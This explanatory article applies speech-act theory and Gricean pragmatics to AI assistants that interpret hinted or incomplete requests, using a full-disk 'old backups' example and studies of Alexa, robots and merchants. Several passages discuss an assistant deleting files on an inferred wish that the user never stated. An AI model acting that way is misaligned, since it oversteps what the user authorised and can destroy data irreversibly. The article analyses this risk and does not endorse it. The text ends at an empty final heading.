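# Indirect and elliptical requests: when an AI assistant should ask before it acts

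## What makes a request indirect or elliptical

An indirect request is worded as something else, such as a question, a complaint or a passing remark. An elliptical request leaves out some of what the hearer needs to carry it out. People often make both kinds and mostly get what they want, because the hearer fills in the rest. How hearers do this is a topic in pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that deals with what speakers mean by their words in a particular situation. It now matters in practice for AI assistants, programs built on language models that can run commands, change files and send messages on a user's behalf. When the user only hints, the assistant has to work out whether the user wanted an action at all, which action, and how much it may do.

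Requests belong to a class of utterances called *directives*, with which a speaker tries to get the hearer to do something. The attempt may be mild, as in an invitation, or forceful, as in an order. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle lists directives as one of five classes of things people do by speaking. He also counts questions as directives, since a person who asks a question is trying to get the hearer to answer it.

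An utterance can be written as F(p), where p is the content and F is the force, meaning what the speaker is doing with that content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the examples "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut". All three have the same content, which the speaker asks about in the first, commands in the second and asserts in the third. Neither content nor force determines the other. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat, and a hearer who understands every word may still not know which.

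Searle distinguishes statements, which succeed if the words fit the world, from directives, which succeed if the world comes to fit the words. Suppose a user who wants a file gone types "that file is still there". The statement is true as long as the file exists, but the directive succeeds only when the file is gone and the statement has become false. A hearer who takes it only as a statement will therefore be satisfied with the situation the user is complaining about.

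### Direct forms, conventional forms and hints

An *indirect directive* has the grammatical form of some other act, such as asking or stating. The usual scale of indirectness comes from the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP), which compared how people in different cultures word requests and apologies. *Requests and apologies* (Blum-Kulka and Olshtain, 1984) is an early report on the project. The scale has three levels. A *direct* form states the directive outright, as in "delete the file". A *conventionally indirect* form is a question or statement that speakers habitually use to make requests, as in "can you delete the file?" A *non-conventionally indirect* form is a hint, such as "that file is still there", which can be understood as a request only from the situation.

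*Read the Room, Read the Image* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can interpret indirect requests with the help of a picture of the scene. It divides the third level into strong and mild hints. A strong hint contains something related to the wanted action and requires one step of inference, while a mild hint contains nothing related and requires two or more. The window examples below come from this paper.

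| Form | Window | File | What the hearer has to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Open the window." | "Delete the file." | Nothing |
| Conventionally indirect | "Can you open the window?" | "Can you delete the file?" | That the question is a request |
| Strong hint | "I wish we had some fresh air." | "That file is still there." | The request and the action, in one step |
| Mild hint | "The air feels stuffy." | "This folder is a mess." | The request, the action and its object, in several steps |

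The boundaries between these forms are less sharp than they look in the table. Even a direct form can be taken another way, so Kim and colleagues' guidelines for annotators are too strict in treating it as having only one possible reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who overhears "shut the door" may have caught the end of "I intend to shut the door". Conventional forms also keep their literal meaning. Blum-Kulka's *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* describes an experiment in which informants labelled sentences as requests, literal questions or open to both interpretations. Half of them, in English and in Hebrew, called sentences like "can you open the window" ambiguous, but all of them called such sentences requests when "please" was added. The informants were judging sentences on a list, though, and in a real conversation the context would often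 have made the meaning clear without "please".

### What an elliptical request leaves out

An *elliptical request* omits the action, its object or its extent, which the hearer needs to know to carry it out. A request can be elliptical without being indirect, and vice versa. "Delete the old ones" is a direct imperative, but it doesn't specify what to delete or how old it must be. "Could you delete draft-2.txt from my Downloads folder?" is indirect because it is phrased as a question, but it includes everything the hearer needs.

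Some messages are both very indirect and very elliptical. For example, a programmer may paste twenty lines of error output into the chat and add nothing else. The programmer may want the assistant to repair the fault, explain it, or judge whether it matters, but has written no verb or grammatical mood from which to guess the force. The CCSARP levels fit such a message badly because they describe sentences that a speaker has put together; the nearest level is the hint. The pasted text may even contain an imperative, such as "run the repair tool and try again", but those words come from whoever wrote the software, and the user may be pasting them because the repair tool didn't help.

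### Relevance, clarity and what a speaker implies

The standard explanation of why such fragments can be expected to work starts from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice observes that talk is normally a joint effort with a purpose or direction that both parties accept. His *cooperative principle* is the expectation that each contribution will be what that purpose requires at that point. He places four groups of maxims under this principle. The maxims of *quantity* are to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Those of *quality* are to avoid saying what one believes false or lacks adequate evidence for. The single maxim of *relation* is to be relevant, and the maxims of *manner* are to be clear. Grice stated the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information, but he called that too narrow and wanted the scheme to cover talk that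 influences or directs what others do, which includes directives.

Hearers interpret hints mainly through Grice's maxim of relation, which is to be relevant. Grice compares it to help in a kitchen: a cook who is mixing a cake doesn't expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. If a user who is clearing out a folder writes "that file is still there", the hearer presumes that the remark bears on that task and looks for the connection. Grice acknowledged that the maxim leaves much unexplained, including how relevance shifts during a conversation and how people may legitimately change the subject. This matters for an assistant because a remark made after one task may belong to that task or open another.

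The maxim of manner has four parts: avoid obscurity, avoid ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly. An elliptical request is brief but risks being ambiguous. Grice recognizes that a speaker sometimes can't satisfy one maxim without breaking another, though he illustrates this with a different clash, in which a man asked where a friend lives answers "somewhere in the South of France" because he doesn't know the town. A user who types four words can usually be excused for the ambiguity because the hearer already knows the rest. This shared knowledge is part of the *common ground*, which is what speaker and hearer both take for granted and know that they share. Grice requires something close to it, since the hearer can work out what a speaker implies only from facts that are available to both of them and that both know or assume to be available. With an assistant, the excuse can fail without the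 user noticing, because the user remembers last week's conversation and the assistant may have no record of it.

A *conversational implicature* is something a speaker means but doesn't say, which the hearer infers by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In Grice's example, a driver beside a stalled car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so he implies that it is, or at least may be, open. He hasn't said so, and what he said is still true if the garage turns out to be closed.

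For the same reason, a speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. Grice describes two ways this can happen. The speaker may add a clause that withdraws the implicature, such as "I do not mean to imply..." (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*), or the context may remove it. Grice makes the point about implicatures that a form of words normally carries, but it also holds for a one-off hint. A user can coherently say "That file is still there. Leave it for now, I only wanted to mention it", but not "Delete the file, and I'm not asking you to delete it". Context removes the hint if, for example, the user is checking what survived a disk crash. "That file is still there" is then good news, not a request to delete it.

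An implicature can also be vague. Several explanations may each make a remark relevant, and Grice notes that the list of them may be open-ended. What the speaker implied is then one or another of those explanations. For a request, each possible account of what the user wants done is a *reading*. Inferring the most likely reading from the words takes several steps, and when the request is a hint, more than one reading is usually still plausible afterward.

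### Doubt about force, content and scope

Readings can differ in three respects. One is *uncertainty about force*, which is doubt about whether the user requested an action at all. "Can you delete files on the server?" may be a request or a question about the assistant's permissions. "You can delete the old ones" raises a similar doubt because it may only give permission. Searle classes permitting as a directive, partly because of its syntax, but concedes that giving permission removes a restriction and isn't strictly an attempt to get anyone to do anything.

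*Uncertainty about content* is doubt about which action the user requested. "Do something about that log file" is plainly a directive, but the user may want the file compressed, emptied or deleted. *Uncertainty about scope* is doubt about how far the action may go. In "delete the old log files", both the force and the action are clear, but the user hasn't said how old, in which folders, or whether to move the files to the bin or delete them permanently. In Searle's notation, scope would be part of p. It deserves its own name because an assistant can choose the right action and still do too much of it.

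### The full disk

A short message can combine all of this, as when a user writes to an assistant with access to the machine: "Disk nearly full again. Those old backups..."

The first sentence is a statement. The second has no verb and trails off. On the CCSARP scale the message is a hint, and a fairly strong one, since it mentions the backups. It is also elliptical, because it leaves out the action, gives no date for "old", and uses "those" for backups that the user assumes the assistant can identify. "Again" relies on common ground too, since it refers to an earlier occasion when the disk filled up and somebody presumably did something about it. The maxim of relation connects the two sentences. A user who mentions backups right after a full disk probably sees them as the cause of the problem or as the remedy, but the maxim doesn't settle what should happen to them.

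Four readings are reasonable:

- The user wants the assistant to delete the old backups.
- The user wants them out of the way but kept, so the assistant should move them to another drive or compress them.
- The user wants a report on how much space they take up, how old they are and whether they are really the problem.
- The user wants nothing done and was only remarking on the state of the disk.

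These four possibilities are enough to work with, but there are others. For example, "again" might mean that the user is tired of the pattern and wants a backup schedule that keeps fewer copies.

The last reading differs from the other three in force, because only on that reading has the user requested nothing. The other three differ from one another in content, since the requested act is deleting, moving or compressing, or reporting. A user who wants a report is asking a question, which on Searle's account is a directive too, so a request for a report has the same force as a request for a deletion. Within the second reading, moving and compressing also differ in content. None of the four readings is distinguished from the others by scope. Questions of scope arise within whichever reading is right, such as which backups count as old, whether the assistant may touch the most recent one, or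 whether a report may involve opening the files.

The fourth reading is easy to underrate, because a user who would be glad to see the backups gone hasn't necessarily asked for their deletion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who asks a smoker whether he intends to quit. She probably hopes that he will, but she can show that hope without suggesting that he quit. Whether she also suggested it depends on whether she meant him to take her question that way and gave him the means to tell. The philosopher Rod Bertolet goes further, holding that every supposed indirect request is only a sign of what the speaker wants or hopes. His critics answer that the smoker has still received a suggestion. An assistant needn't take a side, because on either view good evidence of what the user would like is weaker evidence of what the user has requested.

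An assistant can misread this message in two ways. *Over-interpretation* is acting on more than the user's words and context support, such as wiping every backup on the drive. *Under-interpretation* is taking the words so literally that the assistant misses an evident request, for example by only agreeing that the disk is nearly full. Kim and colleagues found both errors in the models they tested. Some read an elaborate hint into a simple utterance, and others stuck to the literal meaning.

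The assistant can also avoid guessing silently by asking a question or stating its assumption. A *clarifying question* is a question the assistant asks to find out what the user wants, such as "What would you like to do about the backups?" A *permission question* is a clarifying question that names the action the assistant has inferred and asks whether to take it, such as "Shall I delete the backups from before January?" With a *stated assumption*, the assistant goes ahead without asking and says which reading it chose, as in "I took this as a request to see what is using the space, so here are the backups by size and date." The right choice for the full disk depends on how likely each reading is and how much harm a mistake would do.

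## Working out what the user wants done

People usually understand the purpose of a hint without noticing that they inferred it. Searle and Grice each wrote this inference out as an argument, so we can check each step. For the full-disk message, the early steps hold but the last one fails.

### From a question about ability to a request

Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979), which first appeared in 1975, deals with speakers who mean what they say and mean something more as well. A speaker who says "I want you to do it" is stating a wish, but the main purpose of the statement is to make a request. Searle's best-known example is a question at the dinner table: "Can you pass the salt?" Slightly condensed, the hearer reasons as follows:

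1. The speaker has asked whether the hearer can pass the salt.
2. The speaker is presumably cooperating, so the question has a point.
3. Nobody at dinner is likely to be curious about the hearer's abilities, and the speaker probably knows already that the answer is yes.
4. The question therefore probably has some further point.
5. A request makes sense only if the hearer can carry it out, and the speaker has just asked about that very condition.
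6. People at dinner use salt and pass it to one another.
7. No other point is plausible, so the speaker is probably requesting the salt.

The first four steps establish that the speaker wants something beyond an answer, and the other three work out what that is. Steps 3 and 6 rely on facts about dinners, which the hearer couldn't learn just from knowing English. The conclusion is only probable, and it depends on the hearer having looked for other explanations and found none.

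In "Disk nearly full again. Those old backups...", the user states a problem and mentions some files rather than asking about ability, so the first step is different. The second step still applies. The third is weaker here. An assistant with access to the machine can check the disk itself, so the user probably isn't writing just to inform it, though people do also grumble. Step 5 has a counterpart, since a full disk is a reason to want something done about large old files. At step 6, however, the background facts support several readings, because people with full disks delete old backups, move them, compress them, or first check how big they are. Step 7 then fails because whichever point the assistant settles on, others remain plausible.

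### How an implicature is calculated

Grice gives a more general pattern. In his example, one person asks another how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other answers that the friend likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison looks irrelevant, but the speaker shows no sign of refusing to cooperate. It becomes relevant if, and only if, the speaker thinks the friend might be dishonest. The speaker knows that the hearer can work this out, and so has implied that the friend might be dishonest.

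Grice accepts that hearers often grasp an implicature by intuition, but he counts it as a conversational implicature only if an argument could replace the intuition. This is a good requirement for an assistant. If it can't argue from the user's message to deletion in particular, deletion is a guess and not something the user implied.

One clause in Grice's pattern is too weak for requests. It is met if the speaker either intends the hearer to draw the conclusion or is merely willing to let the hearer draw it. On Searle's account, someone making a request must intend the hearer to recognize it as a request.

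To apply the maxim of relation, a hearer can ask why the speaker said this, to this hearer, at this moment. Asking why the user mentioned the backups connects them to the full disk. The hearer matters because the user was writing to an assistant that can change files, whereas the same words to a colleague in another office would most likely be a complaint. The timing matters because an earlier turn can reverse the meaning. If the assistant had just asked which files the user would hate to lose, "those old backups" would be a reason to leave them alone.

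The maxim of manner adds evidence from the wording. A speaker who is brief usually thinks the rest is obvious, so the hearer should assume whatever is normal in the situation. Unusual wording suggests that something is out of the ordinary. Grice imagines a reviewer who writes that a singer "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home sweet home", instead of writing that she sang it. Readers conclude that something was badly wrong with the singing. The linguist Stephen Levinson later turned both observations into general principles. By the same reasoning, a user who writes "make the old backups disappear from this folder" may want something other than plain deletion, perhaps to move the files somewhere else, since "delete the old backups" would have been shorter.

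People leave out what they think is obvious, but also what they don't know or would rather not say. Brevity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the user thinks the rest is obvious. In one of Grice's examples, a teacher's reference for a philosophy job praises only the candidate's English and attendance, because the teacher doesn't want to write that the candidate is no good at philosophy. A user who trails off after "those old backups" may think the action is obvious, or may not have decided on one, in which case the assistant has no decision to infer.

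So the maxims can make it likely that the user requested something without determining what. Deleting the backups, moving them and reporting on them would each make the second sentence relevant to the first, and the user has been equally brief about all three. Adding "please" would make it almost certain that the user is requesting something, but "Those old backups, please" still doesn't name an action.

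### What the speaker already knows

Whether "can you" introduces a question or a request depends heavily on what the speaker already knows, the subject of Searle's third step. In *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* (2020), Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues turned this part of the inference into rules that a computer can apply. They searched more than 15,000 utterances from three collections of task dialogues for pairs in which nearly the same words were a request in one context and a plain question in another. They found 20 pairs and wrote a logic program to interpret them.

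The program's listener treats "Can you do A?" as a request only if it concludes that the speaker intends the listener to do A and believes the listener is able, willing and obliged to do it. Sarathy and colleagues took these conditions from earlier work by Gretchen Brown, along with her *better-knowledge principle*, the idea that information flows from whoever knows more about the matter. If the speaker doesn't know whether the listener can do A, the question is probably a real one, because the answer would be useful. A request becomes more likely when both already know that the listener can do it, since the speaker would learn nothing from the answer.

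The form of a sentence determines which reading needs evidence. "Can you do A?" has the form of a question, so the program treats it as a question unless there is evidence against that reading, and treats it as a request only if there is positive evidence for one. The evidence can come from the task, the roles of the two parties, what has happened so far, and who and what is present. In the worked example, a person directing a robot that is arranging boxes has seen that it has arms, has given it several orders, and has watched it pick up a box. When the person then asks "Can you grab the box?", the program infers a request.

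The same reasoning helps with "Can you delete files on the server?" A user who watched the assistant delete files there this morning already knows that it can, and is probably asking it to delete files without saying which ones. A user who connected the assistant to the server a minute ago probably wants to know what permissions it has. Sarathy and colleagues criticize an earlier robot design by Wilske and Kruijff for ignoring this difference. In that design, if the robot finds that it can perform an action, it treats the question as a request and acts immediately, whatever the speaker believed. An assistant built this way would delete files when a new user was only asking about its permissions.

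The conditions are less useful for the backups. Users generally know that an assistant with access to the machine can delete files, and they expect it to be willing and to follow instructions. Deleting, moving and reporting therefore all meet the conditions on ability, willingness and obligation, and only the user's intention distinguishes them. The program infers this intention mainly from the current task, treating an action as the speaker's goal if the task requires it. Freeing disk space doesn't require deleting the backups, since moving them would also work, so under this rule the assistant can't infer a request for deletion.

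That is a sensible result, but the rule works only if someone has listed what each task requires. Sarathy and colleagues did this by hand for arranging boxes, and nobody could do it for everything people use a computer for. They also kept revising the program until it handled all 20 pairs, and they left tests on other material to future work, so its success on those pairs isn't evidence that it would succeed elsewhere.

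### Inferring the goal behind the words

Forty years earlier, Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* started from the speaker's goals. It treats speaking as a kind of planned action. Every action has preconditions and effects, and a person with a goal puts together actions that will lead to it. The hearer reasons backward from the action to the goal. A typical rule is that someone who wants to perform an action plausibly wants its effects. When a customer asks "Where are the steaks?", a store clerk can infer that the customer wants steaks, decide to fetch them and reply "How many do you want?"

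In the full disk example, an assistant can infer fairly safely that the user wants more free space, but it may still not know what the user wants it to do. Deleting the backups, compressing them and moving them elsewhere would all free up space, and reporting their size would be a reasonable first step toward any of these.

Perrault and Allen also distinguish two ways a hearer might come to answer "Can you tell me the secret?" by telling it. The hearer may assume that the speaker only wanted to know whether the hearer could tell it, infer that the speaker would also like to know the secret, and tell it to be helpful. Or the hearer may recognize that the speaker intended the hearer to infer all this, and so recognize a request. The difference matters in the case of the steak customer because, as Perrault and Allen point out, the clerk might offer to fetch the steaks even if the customer had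 meant to pick them up in person.

Deleting backups without being asked can do much more harm than fetching steaks without being asked. An assistant that deletes them because it infers "this user would be better off with more space" has taken the helpful route, so it can't say afterward that it was doing what the user asked. The requesting route also needs the premise that the user meant the assistant to draw that conclusion and act on it. Nothing in the message shows that the user meant it to delete backups in particular.

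Perrault and Allen implemented their account in a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station, and it could handle every example in the paper. They chose the station partly because travelers at an information counter have few goals. Even there, context can overturn the usual interpretation. A parent leaving a child at the station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes. None of their inference rules guarantees its conclusion, so the program uses rules of thumb to rate the alternatives. A computer user has far more possible goals than a rail passenger, so rating the alternatives is a much bigger job for an assistant.

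### Putting numbers on the readings

Bayes' rule provides a way to rate them. If r is a reading and w is the user's words, then

P(r | w) ∝ P(r) × P(w | r)

The probability of a reading given the words is proportional to its prior probability times the chance that this user would choose those words to convey it. The prior comes from background facts like those in Searle's steps 3 and 6, such as what people with full disks generally want and what this user has wanted before. Relation and manner affect the second factor, which measures how natural the words would be if the reading were correct.

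The figures below are invented but reasonable for a user the assistant knows little about. A user who wants the backups deleted might well think the request obvious and trail off. A user who wants them moved would usually say where to, and one who wants a report would usually ask a question. A user who is only grumbling could easily write the message as it stands.

| Reading | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Probability after the message |
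|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 52% |
| Move or compress them | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 5% |
| Report on them | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 17% |
| Do nothing | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 26% |

The products add up to 0.058, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The chances in the third column are small because any exact wording is rare, but only their ratios affect the result.

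Deletion is the most likely reading by a wide margin, yet the user wants something else almost half the time. The probability that the user requested anything is higher, at 74 percent, because it is the sum of three readings. These figures illustrate the limit of the maxims, which is that we can be more certain that the user is making a request than of what the request is. The calculation also assumes that one of these four readings is right, so it slightly overstates the probability of each if the user might want something else, such as a new backup schedule.

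Now suppose the assistant has a record that the disk filled up in the spring and that the user told it to move the old backups to an external drive. The word "again" then refers to an occasion they both know about. The prior for moving rises, say to 0.45, with 0.15 each for deletion and a report and 0.25 for nothing. The chance of this wording is now 0.10 if the user wants the backups moved, since a user who wants the same as last time can leave it unsaid. It is 0.03 if the user wants them deleted, since that user would have to mention the change. With the other two chances as before, the probability of moving rises to 66 percent and that of deletion falls to 7 percent.

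One remembered event has reversed the ranking, though the user's words are the same. An assistant without that record would have made deletion its first choice, and it could not have spotted the problem from the message alone. The rule also works only if the second factor describes the actual user. When someone who always types complete commands trails off, the message is more likely to be a grumble than a similar one from someone who writes everything in fragments.

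### Convention and relevance theory

People at dinner don't seem to reason through seven steps before passing the salt. In 1978 the linguist Jerry Morgan proposed that "can you" keeps its literal meaning but English speakers conventionally use it to make requests, so a hearer could work the request out in Searle's way but doesn't have to. The linguist Jerrold Sadock had gone further in 1974. Ruytenbeek explains in *Indirect Speech Acts* that Sadock considered "can you" sentences ambiguous in the language itself, citing how they behave with "please". "Can you please close the window?" can only be a request for action, whereas "Can you close the window, please?" could still be a question in a survey. Ruytenbeek doubts that this solution extends beyond "can" and "will" to the many other ways of making a request.

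Morgan seems to be right about "can you". "Are you able to delete the file?" has the same literal meaning as "Can you delete the file?" but sounds much more like a real question. On Grice's account, an implicature that comes from what a speaker says should survive rewording, unless the wording itself matters. Grice could reply that "are you able to" is slightly odd and so suggests an unusual meaning. But it is odd mainly because "can you" is the established form for requests, so he would be conceding most of Morgan's claim. Grice also allows that an implicature may become conventional over time, though he wants special justification in each case.

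Conventions cover little beyond such stock forms. Perrault and Allen make this point against the linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff, who had proposed rules that lead directly from a literal form to an indirect one. The rules don't cover "Is the salt near you?", which can be a request, or explain why "Do I want the salt?" can't be one. On the plan-based account, the second question has no place in a plan to get the salt because people don't find out what they want by asking someone else. No convention covers the backups message either, which is a noun phrase followed by three dots. Even when a convention establishes that a message is a request, as in "can you delete the old ones?", the assistant still has to infer which ones are old.

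Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson set out in their 1986 book *Relevance*, replaces Grice's maxims with the single expectation that an utterance will be worth the effort of understanding it. Hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first that meets this expectation. This is more realistic than a full comparison of readings. It also explains how people manage with hints that have an open-ended list of possible explanations, since they never go through the whole list.

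The stopping rule works because speakers choose their words so that the hearer will think of the intended interpretation first. To do this, they need to know what will come easily to that hearer. People know this fairly well about friends and colleagues but much less well about an assistant, because they can't see what is in its records or which commands it has ready. An assistant that has a delete command and no record of last spring may come to deletion first, for reasons the user couldn't have foreseen. Relevance theory may well describe how people understand each other better than the maxims do, but it is risky as a procedure for an assistant whenever a second acceptable reading would lead to a different action.

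### Whether people treat a machine as a cooperative partner

All these accounts assume that the user expects the hearer to cooperate. One objection is that people don't talk to machines this way, and a fragment typed to an assistant is more like a search query than a hint to a colleague.

Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, provide some evidence against this. In 2019 the team, mostly Amazon researchers, had 23 regular users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa talk to a device in a laboratory, rate its replies from one to five and discuss their ratings with a researcher. The team identified over 700 exchanges, out of 2,279, in which Alexa might have violated one of Grice's maxims. Relevance was the most frequent problem, with 471 cases in the paper's table (the text gives 428), against 135 for quantity, 109 for manner and 7 for quality. Replies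 that violated relevance also tended to get lower ratings than the others.

The participants judged Alexa somewhat differently from how they would judge a person. One asked about different kinds of bananas, heard only about red ones, and gave the reply a two. Another heard a whole encyclopedia paragraph on astronomy and gave it a five. They particularly disliked Alexa starting an exchange or making suggestions they hadn't asked for. Panfili and colleagues therefore propose a further maxim, *Priority*, which puts the human's initiative first. If users of today's assistants feel the same, an assistant should hesitate to treat a remark about the disk as an invitation to act.

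The study supports only part of what the Gricean account needs. It shows that users expect relevant replies from a machine, but participants judged what Alexa said, and the study didn't examine how they worded their own side of the exchange. The researchers also applied the maxims themselves when they sorted the exchanges, so it isn't surprising that many problems fitted. A good rating also doesn't mean that the machine understood the request. One participant, following a prompt, asked for the weather in Mordor without knowing it was fictional. Alexa misheard and gave the weather for Vidor, Texas, and the participant decided the answer was probably right and gave it a five.

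Work with robots provides better evidence on wording. Sarathy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Tom Williams and colleagues, which found that people often use indirect requests when directing robots in a task. When an indirect request fails, people often try another indirect one. Users who saw the robot only as a device for executing commands would probably switch to plain commands at that point.

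The objection does hold for some users. Under Grice's conditions, a speaker implies something only if they think the hearer can work it out. A user who thinks of the assistant as a search box doesn't think this, so their short messages are a typing habit and imply nothing about what is obvious. In the Bayesian version, such a user would type a fragment almost regardless of what they wanted, so the fragment is weak evidence for any reading. The assistant has to rely mainly on the prior or find out more.

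Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models in Dialogue*, accept that conversations between people and AI are cooperative but point out that they aren't symmetric. They propose six maxims for these conversations, rewording Grice's four categories and adding *benevolence*, which concerns harmful content, and *transparency*, which concerns openness about the limits of one's knowledge and abilities. These are standards for good conversation, so they can't show how users actually talk. Transparency addresses a weakness that Grice had less reason to worry about. An assistant that admits it has no record of the last full disk gives the user a chance to explain what "again" refers to.

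Miehling and colleagues argue that nobody can respond relevantly without knowing what the other party needs, so their maxim of relevance implicitly requires a participant who is unsure of the meaning to ask. They observe that training often pushes language models the other way, toward always giving an answer. Applied strictly, the requirement to ask would make an assistant ask all the time, because almost every message leaves some doubt about scope. They don't say how much doubt justifies a question. That depends on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability, since a 48 percent chance of being wrong matters far more for a deletion than for a report.

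## How reliably people and language models recognise indirect requests

The probabilities in the full-disk example were reasonable guesses. Researchers have measured how often hearers take a question or a remark as a request, first with people and more recently with language models. The results also give some idea of whether hearers more often miss requests or mistake plain remarks for requests.

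### How wording and purpose change the answer

In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts*, Clark (1979) describes five experiments in which a caller telephoned 950 shops, banks and restaurants around San Francisco. She asked each merchant one question and wrote down the reply word for word. A merchant who hears "Do you close before seven tonight?" can answer the literal question ("no"), give the further information the caller may want ("we're open until nine"), or do both.

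The table shows the percentage of merchants who gave each kind of reply to some of the questions. The restaurant rows include only restaurants that could truthfully say yes. The few replies not shown were mostly misunderstandings and refusals. A fifth is a standard bottle of spirits, and for half the liquor stores the price in the question was $6 instead of $5.

| Question | Merchants | Literal answer only | Both | Information only |
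|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you tell me what time you close tonight?" | 30 shops | 0 | 0 | 97 |
| "Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight?" | 30 shops | 0 | 23 | 70 |
| "Do you close before seven tonight?" | 30 shops | 13 | 57 | 27 |
| "Does a fifth of Jim Beam cost more than $5?" | 100 liquor stores | 22 | 31 | 46 |
| "Do you accept Master Charge cards?" | 32 restaurants | 94 | 6 | 0 |
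| "Do you accept credit cards?" | 45 restaurants | 44 | 38 | 16 |
| "Do you accept any kinds of credit cards?" | 39 restaurants | 10 | 56 | 33 |

When the caller used the stock phrase "could you tell me", no merchant answered only "yes". When she asked "do you close before seven", 13 percent gave only the literal answer, and 22 percent did so for the whiskey question. These merchants missed the intended requests for the closing time and the price. Their mistake is understandable, since a caller might want to know only whether the shop will still be open at seven.

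Clark calculated two estimates from a, the share of merchants who gave only the literal answer, and b, the share who gave both the literal answer and their hours. The chance that a merchant took the literal question seriously is q = a + b, and the chance that a merchant heard a request behind it is r = b / (a + b). For "do you close before seven", leaving out the unclassifiable replies, q is 0.72 and r is 0.81. The formula for r excludes the merchants who gave their hours straight away, although they evidently heard a request too. Counting them, 87 percent of the merchants responded to the request. Clark acknowledges that other ways of calculating the estimates fit the data equally well, so the raw percentages are safer to rely on.

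Some merchants checked before answering, with questions such as "The time we close?" Among the shops in the first experiment, merchants interrupted this way in 14 percent of the calls where the caller asked "do you close before seven", and in none where she used "could you tell me" or "would you mind". Stock wording didn't always prevent interruptions. When the caller used "could you tell me" with liquor stores, 14 percent interrupted if she wanted the closing time. If she wanted the price of a whiskey, 59 percent did, because they had to confirm the brand and bottle size. The counts include merchants who asked the caller to repeat herself or muttered part of the question, so they overstate how many asked what she wanted.

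An experiment with bank clerks tested wording more cleanly. When asked "Can you tell me what the interest is on your regular savings account?", 16 percent of them said yes or something similar before giving the rate. When "can you" became "are you able to", 35 percent answered the literal question. This supports Morgan's view that "can you" is an established way to make requests. Nearly all the clerks gave the rate either way, so the wording mainly affected how seriously they took the literal question about ability. Adding "please" to "can you" halved the literal answers to 8 percent, but with 50 clerks in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

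The caller's apparent purpose also seemed to matter. In another experiment, she introduced the whiskey question with either "I want to buy some bourbon" or "I've got $5 to spend". The share of merchants who answered the literal question was 50 percent after the first opening and 67 percent after the second, which gave her an obvious reason to want a yes or no. The evidence is weak because the difference is significant on a one-sided test but would not be on the more usual two-sided test.

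The restaurants show the effect of purpose much more clearly. Clark argues that they worked out which cards the caller probably owned from how she phrased the question. Someone with a single card asks about that card and needs only a yes or no, whereas someone who asks about "any kinds of credit cards" probably has several and needs the list. Of the restaurants that took no cards and were asked one of the general questions, 38 percent mentioned another way to pay, usually a personal check. They had recognised that the caller wanted to pay without cash. However, naming a card does not always show that the restaurant recognised a request. Restaurants that took only one card always named it, probably because a bare "yes" would have misled the caller.

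When a caller asked restaurants "Do you accept credit cards?", 54 percent listed the cards they accepted and 44 percent just said yes. Clark thinks they were all unsure whether she wanted the list, rather than half being certain she did and half certain she didn't. In his view, those who listed their cards did so because the list would be useful if she wanted it and harmless if she didn't. An assistant that is unsure what a user wants can likewise report how much space the backups take up, but deleting them could do harm if the user didn't want that.

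He also suggests that the speaker's own intention may be indefinite. Someone who asks "What did you think of *Vanity Fair*?" may be hinting that the book is due back at the library while deliberately leaving the hearer free to ignore the hint. Even a hearer who understood the speaker perfectly couldn't say whether the question was definitely a request.

### When a hearer takes every question literally

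The merchants risked little by missing a request, because the caller could ask again. Zhang, Ratnayake and colleagues (2025), in *Can you pass that tool?*, studied how people work with a hearer that misses every indirect request. They had 36 people work with a robot to build a structure from foam bricks, sort cubes and polish a prism. Two experimenters secretly controlled the robot's movements and speech. The robot acted on indirect requests for half the participants and responded only to the literal meaning for the others. When someone in the second group asked "Can you move it to here please?", it answered "Yes, I can do that" and did not move.

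Participants whose robot understood indirect requests rated it higher on all four questionnaires. The paper's coefficients correspond to odds of a higher rating that were about 2.6 times as great for how fluently the team worked, 3 times for trust in the robot's performance, 10 times for sharing a goal with it and 15 times for how human it seemed. These figures are rough because each group had only 18 people, and the plausible range for sharing a goal runs from about 3 to 36 times. The ratings measure how people felt about the robot, which may differ from how quickly or accurately they worked.

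According to the interviews and the experimenters' observations, participants with the literal robot often thought it had misheard their indirect requests, so they repeated them slowly, word by word. Most later switched to direct commands, but some slipped back into "can you" without meaning to. A user whose hint fails may likewise not realize that it failed because it was indirect.

These results don't establish that an assistant should act on hints whenever it can. Zhang and colleagues measured what happens when a robot misses a request, but not what happens when it acts on a request nobody made. The robot that understood hints was also guided by people who could see the table and knew the task. Some participants said they would prefer direct commands for high-risk work, where a misunderstanding could do harm.

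The results may only partly apply to typed requests. One participant found it easier to give plain commands in writing, because speaking left less time to prepare them, and another said he was usually more direct with a text-based language model. Typing may make the polite "can you" less automatic, though people can still type fragments like the full-disk message.

### Which way language models err

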